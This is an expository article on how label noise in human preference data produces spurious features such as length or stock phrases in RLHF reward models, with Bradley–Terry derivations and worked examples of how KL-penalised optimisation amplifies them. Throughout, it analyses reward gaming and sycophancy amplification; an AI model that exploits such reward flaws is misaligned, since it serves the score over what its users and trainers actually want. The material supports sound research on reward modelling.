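# How Label Noise Produces Spurious Correlations in Reward Models for Text Generation

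## How reward models are trained from human labels, and what label noise is

A reward model scores generated text. It learns to do this from human judgements of earlier texts, and developers then use its scores to train a text generator or to choose among the generator's outputs. The method suits tasks such as summarisation, where people can recognise a good result but can't write a formula for one. If annotators get some judgements wrong, which is called label noise, and the mistakes correlate with a superficial property such as length, the reward model can learn to reward that property. The generator can then produce many texts that have it. A property that predicts the labels without making the text better is called a spurious feature. A core feature is a property that makes the text better or worse at the task.

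The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on raw text. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, but human preferences remain the main signal for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

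### From human labels to a trained generator

Conditional text generation means producing text from a given input, such as a summary of an article or post, or a translation of a sentence. The generator assigns a probability π(y | x) to each output y given the input x, and it builds y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When the generator is trained with rewards, researchers call it a policy, because each token is a choice that affects the reward. Whether a summary is good depends on the post as well as the summary, but its length and stock phrases are visible in the summary alone.

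Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts in three steps:

1. They sampled several summaries of each post, some from models and some written by people, and sent pairs of them to annotators, who chose the better one.
2. They fitted a reward model to those choices. It started as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
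3. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

Developers can repeat the cycle with summaries from the improved policy. The method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs in much the same way.

Suppose there are ten posts, each with two summaries, one longer than the other. The longer summary is better for five of the posts, and the shorter one is better for the other five. A careful annotator reads everything and picks the better summary each time, while a hurried annotator always picks the longer one.

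### Ratings, error spans and preference pairs

The simplest label is a rating. In translation, annotators often score an output from 0 to 100, a method called Direct Assessment. Developers can fit a reward model directly to these ratings, for instance by minimising the squared difference between the model's score and the annotator's.

Marked error spans are more detailed. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) asks annotators to highlight each error in a translation, mark it as minor or major, and then give the translation an overall score. In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data into a computer. The annotator marked two separate words for this one mistake and gave the translation a score of 70. The older and more elaborate scheme in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) also has annotators assign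 each error a category.

To train on spans, developers can label each token 1 if it lies outside an error and 0 if it lies inside, so that the reward model scores single words. They can also turn the spans into one number, commonly by subtracting 5 for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Kocmi and colleagues point out that this sum does not adjust for the length of the text, so repeating a passage with two major errors changes its score from −10 to −20. The score can therefore depend on length even when no annotator makes a mistake.

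The third format is the preference pair, which is two outputs for the same input and a label recording which one the annotator preferred. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers. Ratings can also be converted easily into pairs. *Remedy-R* (2025), a system for judging translations, treats the translation with the higher human rating as the preferred one and drops pairs with equal ratings.

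### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training on preference pairs usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices relate to underlying scores. If outputs A and B for input x have scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), the chance that the annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between the two scores is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives an even chance, a margin of 1 gives about 73%, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%, so labels are more dependable when the margin is wide. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, because only the difference matters. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

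Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on differences in score.

Suppose the model already scores the better of two summaries 2 points above the other. If the annotator picked the better one, the loss is 0.13 and the pair changes the model little. If the annotator picked the worse one, the loss is 2.13. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, so it is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the mistaken one. The loss formula doesn't account for annotator error, so a mistaken label on a clear pair like this one produces a gradient about seven times as large as a correct label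 would.

### The KL-penalised objective

In the last step the policy π learns to maximise the average score of its own outputs, minus a penalty for moving away from the model π₀ that it started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the policy's outputs. The weight λ (β in many papers) sets the size of the penalty. If the policy becomes ten times as likely as π₀ to write a particular summary, that summary's reward falls by about 2.3λ.

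Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent, because the annotators in their style tasks judged only style. The penalty measures only distance from π₀, so a better summary and a merely longer one receive the same penalty if the policy has shifted its probabilities equally far to produce them.

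Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest score.

### Random errors, systematic errors and close calls

Label noise consists of labels that differ from the judgement they are meant to capture, so whether a label is noisy depends on the target judgement. Stiennon and colleagues' target was their own view of how faithfully a summary conveys a post to someone who cannot read it, and they hired annotators to judge summaries on their behalf. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses a "gold" reward model as the target and counts a label as noisy if it contradicts the order of the gold scores. It puts the share of noisy labels in commonly used preference pairs at 20 to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling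 from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, inattention, lack of expertise and subjective bias among the causes of label noise.

Random label noise affects every example with the same probability, whatever the text contains. Accidental misclicks are a typical example. Label noise is systematic when its probability or direction depends on a feature of the text. The hurried annotator is one source of systematic noise, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives another, an annotator who always prefers one particular model's outputs, whatever their quality.

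A third kind of noise, between these two, causes more errors on pairs that are close in quality. Gao and colleagues simulate it by letting the annotator prefer A with probability σ((r*(A) − r*(B)) / γ), where r* is the gold score and a larger γ means more errors. With γ = 1, a pair that differs by 0.2 gets the wrong label about 45% of the time, and a pair that differs by 3 only about 5%. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, since harder items should attract more errors. These errors depend on the text only through the difference in quality between the two outputs, and they do not favour the longer summary.

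Suppose that one summary is clearly better in six of the ten pairs, and that the two summaries are close in quality in the other four. In each group, the longer summary is better in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half.

| Annotator | Expected errors, longer summary better | Expected errors, shorter summary better | Total errors | Pairs won by the longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
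| Careful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slips on one label in five | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Guesses on the four close pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Picks the longer summary on four pairs taken at random | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Always picks the longer summary | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Three of these annotators make two errors each, but only one of the three biases the labels towards longer summaries. It is therefore hard to tell what kind of noise a dataset contains from its error rate alone. The kinds can also overlap in practice. An annotator who cannot tell which of two close summaries is better may choose the longer one, which makes the errors on close pairs systematic.

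Checking whether errors are balanced between the summary shown first and the one shown second does not help either. If the order is random, the hurried annotator who always picks the longer text will be wrong about half the time in either position, just like someone tossing a coin. But this annotator's labels are worse for training than coin tosses, because length predicts every one of them. Menon and colleagues assume that, for each item, the chances of a flip under the two possible true labels add up to less than one, which leaves some signal to learn from. This annotator breaks that assumption. Given the two lengths, one chance is 0 and the other is 1, so they add up to one and the label carries no information about which summary is better.

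Papers on label noise define the same terms differently. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) follows a common convention in which noise is "completely at random" if it depends on neither the text nor the true label, "at random" if it depends only on the true label, and "not at random" if it also depends on the text. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, classifies most text-dependent errors as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses. The hurried annotator's labels could therefore be "at random" in one paper and "not at random" in another. Both schemes also group errors on close pairs with errors that favour length, although the two can have very different effects on a reward for length.

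The Bradley–Terry model also makes the meaning of "noise" ambiguous, because under it even a faultless annotator sometimes prefers the lower-scoring output. Menon and colleagues would not call this noise, since they use the word for errors added to whatever uncertainty the clean labels already have. Gao and colleagues would, and their formula with γ = 1 is the Bradley–Terry model. The choice of definition affects any estimate of how noisy a dataset is. It matters less for spurious features, where the main concern is whether the errors favour outputs with a particular feature.

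### Three sources of wrongly high reward

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022), published at the ACL conference in 2023, distinguishes three ways bad text can earn a high score, one of which is labelling errors.

**Labelling errors** occur when annotators mislabel a group of examples in the same way. The paper's hypothetical example is a system that learns to negotiate from annotators who carelessly mark all long paragraphs as effective. In slides by Pang and colleagues, the careless annotators accept anything containing "according to Wikipedia" as truthful. The hurried annotator of the ten pairs also makes this kind of error.

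**Correlations in correctly labelled data.** A spurious feature can predict the labels even when every label is correct, because of how someone chose the texts or the annotators. If every translation containing "united nations" happens to be good, the reward model may learn to reward the phrase. Likewise, if the longer summary had been better for nine of the ten posts, the careful annotator's correct labels would have favoured length.

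The reward model must also score text unlike its training data, and its training doesn't determine what those scores should be. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the scored text covariate shift or distribution shift. If all twenty summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, the labels would not directly constrain the score of a summary with two tokens or five hundred.

Labelling errors and natural correlations both produce spurious correlations in the training data. When the data doesn't cover a kind of output, the reward model may score it high or low.

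A policy may learn to write bloated summaries for high reward because a hurried annotator favoured longer summaries, because the choice of posts accidentally correlated length with preference, or because the reward model happens to give high scores to texts of unfamiliar length. These causes look much alike in the policy's outputs, and the usual check on a reward model, pairwise accuracy, does not separate them. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the labelled winner higher, and those pairs normally come from the same annotators and the same pool of texts as the training pairs. The held-out pairs therefore contain the same kinds of annotator error and the same accidental correlation, and neither set contains the unfamiliar outputs. If the hurried annotator always chose the longer summary, a model that scored summaries by length alone would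 reach 100% accuracy on that annotator's labels.

The sources can also make one another worse. If labelling errors teach the reward model to favour length, the policy learns to write summaries longer than any in the training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Someone who looks only at the final outputs will find them far from the training data and may blame distribution shift for the whole problem.

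Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a case of this kind in *RIVAL*. Their subtitle translator began to add content that was absent from the source, and the reward model scored it well. They attribute the failure to distribution shift, since the policy had moved away from the translations used to train the reward model. That is plausible, but their labeling method could also explain it. In each pair, they labeled a translation by GPT-4o, a strong model, as better than one by a smaller model, so any habit of GPT-4o that did not improve the translation would also have predicted the label. Checking whether added content was already more common among the winners in the training pairs would help tell the two explanations apart.

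Each source needs its own test. To test for labelling errors, someone has to judge a sample of the texts again, more carefully, and check whether the corrections tend to involve the suspected feature. To test for natural correlations, someone has to count how often the feature goes with the better text once the labels are right. Comparing the policy's texts with the training texts reveals uncovered outputs. In real summarisation and translation, the first two tests need trustworthy judgements of quality, which were scarce to begin with. It is also hard to control which spurious correlations a real dataset contains, so Pang and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on Sudoku grids, where a program can check every answer.

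## Theory: how wrong labels become a reward for an irrelevant feature

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that one output beats another equals the share of labels that favor it. If that share is p, the best-fitting reward margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of a win. A share of 0.6 gives a margin of 0.41, and a share of 0.9 gives 2.20. Wrong labels change the reward by changing these shares. Whether they create a reward for a spurious feature depends on which labels are wrong, how many labels there are, and what the reward model can represent.

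### Errors that favour the longer text

Suppose annotators judge carefully 80% of the time and pick the longer text the other 20%. If they prefer the longer text with probability p when judging carefully, it wins 0.8p + 0.2 of all labels. When the two texts are equally good, p = 0.5, so the longer one wins 60% of the labels instead of half. The reward model therefore scores the longer text higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

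A bonus of this size can reverse the order of two texts. If careful annotators prefer the shorter text 60% of the time, it gets only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of all labels, because the hurried labels all go to the longer text. The reward model then ranks the worse text first. The shorter text ranks first only if careful annotators prefer it more than 62.5% of the time.

If annotators simply pick the longer text on a share f of the labels, the longer of two equally good texts gets a reward that is higher by ln((1 + f) / (1 − f)). The shorter text gets the higher reward only if annotators who judge carefully would prefer it with probability above 1 / (2(1 − f)).

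| Labels that simply pick the longer text | Reward gap between equally good texts | Careful preference the shorter text needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 52.6% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 55.6% |
| 20% | 0.41 | 62.5% |
| 30% | 0.62 | 71.4% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 100% |

The error rate understates how often labels are chosen by length. If the longer text is better in half of the pairs, and annotators pick the longer text for a random 20% of the labels and the better text for the rest, only 10% of all labels are wrong.

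Collecting more labels from the same annotators does not remove the bias. When two texts are equally good, annotators will usually pick the longer one in 50% to 70% of cases if there are 100 labels, and in 59% to 61% if there are 10,000. The estimate becomes more precise, but it approaches 60% instead of the 50% expected for texts of equal quality.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about annotators under sustained stress, who may come to prefer emotionally validating replies. If such annotators supply a share f of the labels, and stress raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by δ, the average preference moves by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 0.53 to 0.47, which shifts the reward margin by about 0.12. Independent errors that centre on the right answer average out as labels accumulate,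 but this shift remains. The paper offers a hypothesis and a way to test it, and its values are illustrative. The length example uses the same formula with the same f and a larger δ of 0.5.

### From annotator bias to a reward gap

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general version of this calculation. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that an output either has or lacks.

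They look at mixed pairs, in which one output has the feature and the other does not. For a prompt x, let y₁ be an output with the feature and y₀ one without it, both sampled from the policy as it was before training on the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their mixed-pair bias statistic is

B(x) = average of ln(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁)),

where P is the preference probability among the annotators. For other models of choice, the inverse of the model's link function, which turns score differences into probabilities, replaces the log-odds.

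Their theorem states that B(x) is positive exactly when the reward gap for that prompt is positive. It assumes unlimited labels, a reward function that can give any score to any output, and preferences that some set of scores can reproduce through the link function. If the scores reproduce the preferences, the log-odds for each mixed pair equal the difference between the two scores. Averaging these differences gives the mean score of outputs with the feature minus the mean score of outputs without it, so B(x) equals the reward gap. For equally good texts of two lengths, with 20% of labels hurried, both equal ln 1.5.

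Texts with a feature can win most comparisons even when the average reward gap B is negative. Suppose 90% of long texts each beat any short text 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so repetitive that they win only 1% of the time. Long texts then win 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because a 1% win rate corresponds to very negative log-odds. B can therefore be misleading for a policy that has learned to produce only the highest-scoring texts, since the good long texts still score 0.41 above the short ones.

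Real preferences often fail the theorem's last condition, and the hurried annotators' preferences also fail it once texts differ in quality. When annotators choose by length on 20% of the labels, the margin of a longer text that careful annotators prefer 90% of the time rises by only 0.25, from 2.20 to 2.44. If careful annotators prefer the longer text only 10% of the time, its margin rises by 1.25, from −2.20 to −0.94. No single bonus for length can reproduce both changes.

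Shapira and colleagues have a second theorem for such cases. It guarantees a reward gap of at least

B(x) − e / (δ(1 − δ)),

where e is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and every true and fitted probability on those pairs lies between δ and 1 − δ. With B = 0.41 and δ = 0.2, the gap must be positive if e is below 0.065. With δ = 0.05, e has to be below 0.019. The guarantee is thus weak when annotators are nearly unanimous about some pairs.

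B also includes legitimate preferences, so it can be positive for length even with perfect labels if longer summaries really are better on average. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by studying prompts that contain a false belief, where agreeing with the user is a mistake. To measure annotator bias toward length, a researcher would have to compute B from ordinary labels and from careful ones, and take the difference.

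### Random flips and rare phrases

Random label noise works differently. Suppose it reverses each label with probability ε. An output that careful annotators choose with probability p can now win in two ways. They may choose it and record the choice correctly, with probability (1 − ε)p, or they may reject it and record the opposite, with probability ε(1 − p). Its share of wins is the sum,

(1 − 2ε)p + ε.

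With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the share falls to 0.74 and the reward margin from 2.20 to 1.05. The formula multiplies every share's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε, so if ε is below 0.5, an output that won most of its comparisons before the flips still wins most of them afterwards. Equally good texts still split the labels evenly, so the longer one gets no extra reward.

To compare random and systematic errors, suppose careful annotators choose the better text 90% of the time, and the longer text is better in half of the pairs. The reward model is a logistic regression with two inputs: which text is better and which is longer. Both noisy datasets below have the same overall error rate, with 18% of the labels favouring the worse text.

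| Labels | Better text wins when it is longer | Better text wins when it is shorter | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 0 |
| 10% flipped at random | 82% | 82% | 1.52 | 0 |
| 20% pick the longer text | 92% | 72% | 1.69 | 0.75 |

Random flips reduce the weight on quality more than the hurried labels do, but only the hurried labels also create a large reward for length.

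These figures are for unlimited labels. In a finite dataset, random flips can favour a feature by chance. The effect is small for a feature that differs between the two texts in every pair. If 10,000 pairs of equally good texts were labelled by coin toss, the longer text would usually be preferred in 49% to 51% of pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of at most about 0.04.

Label noise is far more likely to reverse the apparent preference for a rare feature than for a common one. Suppose a phrase appears in five training pairs, each time in the worse text. With a 20% flip rate, the chance that all five labels are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. That is negligible for one phrase, but a large dataset contains very many. Among 100,000 such phrases, about 32 would appear only in texts labeled as winners, and about 5,800 would appear in labeled winners more often than in labeled losers.

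A reward model can then lower its loss by rewarding the phrase. If it correctly scores each of the five mislabelled winners 2 points below the loser, adding 4 points for the phrase cuts the loss on each pair from 2.13 to 0.13. No other training pair contains the phrase, so none pushes its weight back down. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can limit the effect, as can a network that treats similar phrases alike. Pairwise accuracy on held-out data would barely change, because very few held-out pairs contain the phrase, but a policy trained on the reward could learn to use the phrase in every output.

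More labels reduce this problem. If each phrase appeared in 15 pairs instead of five, about 420 of the 100,000 would be in winning texts more often than not, and with 25 pairs about 37 would be. But a larger collection of texts also brings in new rare phrases, so the most reliable way to reduce the problem is to add labels for phrases already in the data.

The calculation also assumes that slips are independent. If one annotator labelled all five pairs and had misunderstood which button meant "better", all five labels would be wrong together. If one annotator in five made this mistake, the chance of five wrong labels would be 0.2 instead of 0.00032. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate a milder form with 1,000 annotators who give one label each and work in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. If the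 labels are otherwise coin tosses, the typical reward gap arising by chance would rise from about 0.06 to 0.29. Such correlation makes accidental patterns larger but does not by itself determine their direction.

### Mean bias and leakage from core features

So far, length and quality have mostly been unrelated. When they are related, training a reward model requires separating the effect of quality on which text wins from the effect of length. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for log-linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper studies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For log-linear models, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between winner and loser. The paper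 also extends its results to ordinary reward models.

For a reward model with one core feature, say faithfulness, and one spurious feature, length, their solution takes a simple form. Scale both features so that the average squared difference within a pair is 1. The weights are then

w(length) = 2(μ(length) − ρ · μ(core)) / (1 − ρ²),

w(core) = 2(μ(core) − ρ · μ(length)) / (1 − ρ²).

Here μ(length) is how much longer winners are than losers on average, μ(core) is how much more faithful they are, and ρ is the average product of the two differences. If longer texts tend to be more faithful, ρ is positive.

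The first mechanism in the paper is mean bias, which enters through μ(length). If length and faithfulness are unrelated, and labelling errors make winners longer than losers by 0.1 on average, length gets a weight of 0.2. The second mechanism is leakage from the core feature, which enters through ρ · μ(core) and can occur even when winners and losers are equally long on average. With μ(core) = 0.2, μ(length) = 0 and ρ = 0.5, length gets a weight of −0.27. Faithful texts tend to be longer in this example, so winners, which are more faithful on average, should also be longer. Because they are not, the model penalises length. With the same means, leakage would produce a reward for length only if ρ were negative.

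By their theorem, if μ(length) or ρ is nonzero, the weight on length is generically nonzero too, except when the two terms cancel. One such case is when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on faithfulness alone, so that winners are longer only because length correlates with faithfulness. With μ(core) = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, μ(length) is then 0.1 and the weight on length is exactly zero. A natural correlation between length and quality therefore need not produce a reward for length. Errors that favour longer texts stop the terms from cancelling. If they raise μ(length) to 0.15 and leave μ(core) unchanged, the weight on length rises to 0.13 and the weight on faithfulness falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

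Moya and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs with labels that depended only on the core features. The spurious weights grew early in training and then slowly fell, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the level the formula predicted. The early growth fits their analysis of the first steps, in which each weight moves in proportion to its own μ. Training corrects for ρ only later. A reward model whose training stops early can therefore keep some reward for length that it would have lost with more training.

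A random flip swaps winner and loser, which reverses the sign of both differences. Flips at rate ε therefore multiply each μ by 1 − 2ε, but they don't change the product of the two differences, so ρ stays the same. At a 20% flip rate, the weights on faithfulness and length both shrink to 60% of their values under clean labels. If the clean labels already produced a reward for length, random flips reduce it.

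The closed form depends on a linear approximation to the logistic function. The approximation is accurate to within 0.02 for margins up to 1 and 0.12 for margins up to 2, so it works better for pairs of similar quality than for pairs with a clear winner. The derivation of the weights also assumes unlimited data. For finite data, the paper divides the loss in performance after deployment into a part that shrinks as labels accumulate and a part that does not. The second part arises because the relationship between spurious features and quality changes between training and deployment, and policy training can itself cause such a change.

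In *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper and its proposed remedy, the researchers describe a test of this prediction on a neural network. When they reversed the correlation between spurious features and quality, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 hardly changed this figure. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that mean bias and leakage are both properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so sampling more pairs does not change them. The test used synthetic data with a built-in correlation, so it supports the claim about data volume more directly than any claim about annotators.

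### When noise hides quality more than length

Noise gives length no relative advantage if flips weaken the core and spurious signals by the same proportion. Suppose the better text wins 90% of comparisons and the longer text wins 70%. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers these shares to 74% and 62%. Quality's margin above chance falls from 40 points to 24, and length's falls from 20 to 12, so quality's margin is still twice as large.

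This equality can fail for wide margins. With 20% flips, no text can win more than 80% of its labels, so flips compress wide margins more than narrow ones. Suppose that in some pairs the texts are equally long and one is better by one step of quality, which gives a margin of 2.20. In the other pairs, one text is better by two steps, which gives a margin of 4.39, and is also one step shorter. With clean labels, a weighted sum fits both kinds of pair with a weight of 2.20 on quality and none on length. Flips reduce the margins to 1.05 and 1.34. A quality weight of 1.05 fits the equally long pairs but predicts 2.09 for the others, and the model can lower that to 1.34 only by adding 0.75 points for each step of length. Random flips therefore produce a reward for length even with unlimited data. If the clearly better texts were longer instead, the flips would produce a penalty for length.

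Errors on close pairs can also make length more predictive relative to quality, even when annotators never consider length. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and half are close. The better text is longer in 80% of the clear pairs, while length is unrelated to quality in the close ones. Annotators label the clear pairs correctly and guess on the close ones. If they labeled every pair correctly, quality would predict all of the labels and length would predict 65% of them. Guessing lowers the figure for quality to 75% but leaves the figure for length at 65%.

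If the reward model can tell which text is better but not by how much, a logistic regression on these labels gives length a weight of 0.42. Length gets this weight because, when the better text is also longer, the pair is more likely to be a clear one and its label is more likely to be right. A model that could measure the size of the quality difference would not need length. The effect would also disappear if length were unrelated to quality in both kinds of pair. Length would gain more weight if annotators' guesses favored the longer text, and according to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, spurious features are especially likely to sway judgements between near-equals.

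A core feature may also be harder to learn than length. Faithfulness probably is, because it depends on the source as well as the summary. Suppose a model needs 1,000 clean labels to learn the relation with length and 5,000 to learn to recognise faithfulness. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces both signals to 60%, so the model needs roughly 1 / 0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels for each, which is about 2,800 for length and 14,000 for faithfulness. A set of 10,000 labels would then be enough for both features if clean, but only for length if noisy. Since the flips weaken both signals equally, length has the advantage only because labels are limited. More labels would remove that advantage, unless length had a reward of its own.

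Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, ask how a network divides its weight between two noisy features. In their model, the core feature determines the label with some added noise, and the spurious feature is then a noisy copy of the recorded label. Minimising the squared error gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

spurious noise variance / (core noise variance + spurious noise variance),

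and the spurious feature gets the rest. If the spurious noise has a variance of 1, a core noise variance of 0.25 gives the core feature 80% of the weight, and a core noise variance of 4 gives it 20%. The result assumes unlimited data and applies to a linear regression task, not to preference pairs. The paper also analyses how a two-layer linear network trains towards this solution.

Ye and colleagues then consider whether refitting only the network's last layer on data without the spurious correlation can repair the damage. They prove that if core noise is smaller than spurious noise, the error after long training is less than twice the best possible. If core noise is larger, the error can be many times the best possible, because the earlier layer has kept too little of the core feature.

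They tested this on images. One dataset paired pictures of objects (the core feature) with pictures of digits (the spurious feature), and they varied the label noise in each separately. Training a pretrained network further, rather than using its features unchanged, improved accuracy by 6.7 points on average when the object labels were less noisy than the digit labels. As the object labels became noisier or the digit labels cleaner, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points. In a second dataset, where the background usually matched the type of bird, further training improved accuracy on the harder of the two background groups by 1.8 points with clean labels and reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% label noise.

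The label flips in the bird dataset depended on the background, so they were not random in the sense used here. To keep the background at odds with the recorded label in 5% of the training images at every noise level, the researchers took half of the flips from birds on the usual background and half from birds on the unusual one. Only 5% of the birds had an unusual background, so at 10% noise this flipped all of their labels. The equivalent in summarisation would be annotators who mislabel every pair in which the shorter summary is better, and a few of the others. Flipping 10% of all the labels at random would have raised the disagreement between background and label from 5% to 14%, weakening the spurious signal as well as the core one.

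## Theory: how optimising the reward multiplies the feature

The labelling errors described so far raise a longer summary's score by a few tenths of a point. Policy training turns a difference in score into a ratio of probabilities that grows exponentially with the difference. A difference of a few tenths can therefore determine what most of the policy's outputs look like.

### The exponential reweighting formula

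For the KL-penalised objective, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for an arbitrary policy π:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) = λ · ln Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term λ · ln Z(x) is the same for every policy, and KL(π ‖ π*) is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy does worse. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory, and says that research on language models largely rediscovered it.

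Papers define β in opposite ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses β for the KL weight λ, while Shapira and colleagues use it for 1/λ, so a large β in their paper means a weak KL penalty.

For any two outputs, the formula multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(reward margin / λ). Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving λ, so values of λ from different systems are comparable only if their rewards are on similar scales.

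*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of annotators prefer one of two outputs, the Bradley–Terry odds are 4 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the policy raises these odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. The 0.12-point shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive for stressed annotators would multiply the odds by 3.3 at λ = 0.1 and by about 160,000 at λ = 0.01.

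The table applies this to annotators who pick the longer text on some of their labels. The two texts are equally good, and the starting model is equally likely to write either.

| Labels that simply pick the longer text | Longer text's share of labels | Its share of outputs, λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
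| 30% | 65% | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At λ = 1, the policy would write the longer text exactly as often as annotators chose it. Slocum and colleagues object to smaller values because they suppress minority views, but add that some sharpening helps when disagreement comes from random error, since it works like a majority vote. It doesn't help with systematic errors, because hurried annotators create a small majority for the longer text and training then makes the policy write the longer text almost every time.

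### A feature in 5% of outputs

Suppose 5% of the starting model's summaries contain a stock phrase that doesn't affect their quality. Suppose also that the reward model scores these summaries 0.8 points higher than the rest, which corresponds to annotators choosing them 69% of the time over equally good summaries without the phrase. With λ = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(0.8/0.2) = e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise from 1:19 to about 2.9:1, which increases the phrase's share of outputs from 5% to 74%.

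The KL penalty does little to stop this. The change raises the average reward by 0.55 points and the penalty by 0.33. Even a policy that produced only summaries with the phrase could keep its divergence from the starting model to ln 20 (about 3.0), whatever their length. With λ = 0.1, its penalty would be 0.30 points, while its reward would rise by 0.76.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about such changes. Let g be any bounded measurement of an output, such as 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Then

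average of g under π* − average of g under π₀ = Cov(g, exp(r / λ)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs. For a feature with starting share p, the right-hand side becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x).

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r / λ) among outputs with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among outputs without it. If summaries without the phrase score 0, the increase in the example is 0.0475 × 53.6 / 3.68 ≈ 0.69, which matches the rise from 5% to 74%.

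When λ is large, the change is approximately p(1 − p) times the reward gap, divided by λ. Its direction then depends only on the sign of the reward gap, which the mixed-pair bias statistic predicts. Under stronger optimisation, the approximation estimates the size of the change poorly. At λ = 0.2, it predicts that the phrase will reach 24% of outputs.

Optimising the reward can multiply a feature without lowering quality. If the reward is a score for quality plus a bonus for the phrase, and the two are independent among the starting model's outputs, the exponential splits into separate factors. The policy then writes summaries of the same quality as it would have without the bonus, but most of them contain the phrase. Similarly, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that average quality rises without limit as λ approaches zero if the reward error is independent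 of quality, extreme errors are sufficiently rare, and quality has no upper limit. They add that real reward errors probably violate the independence assumption.

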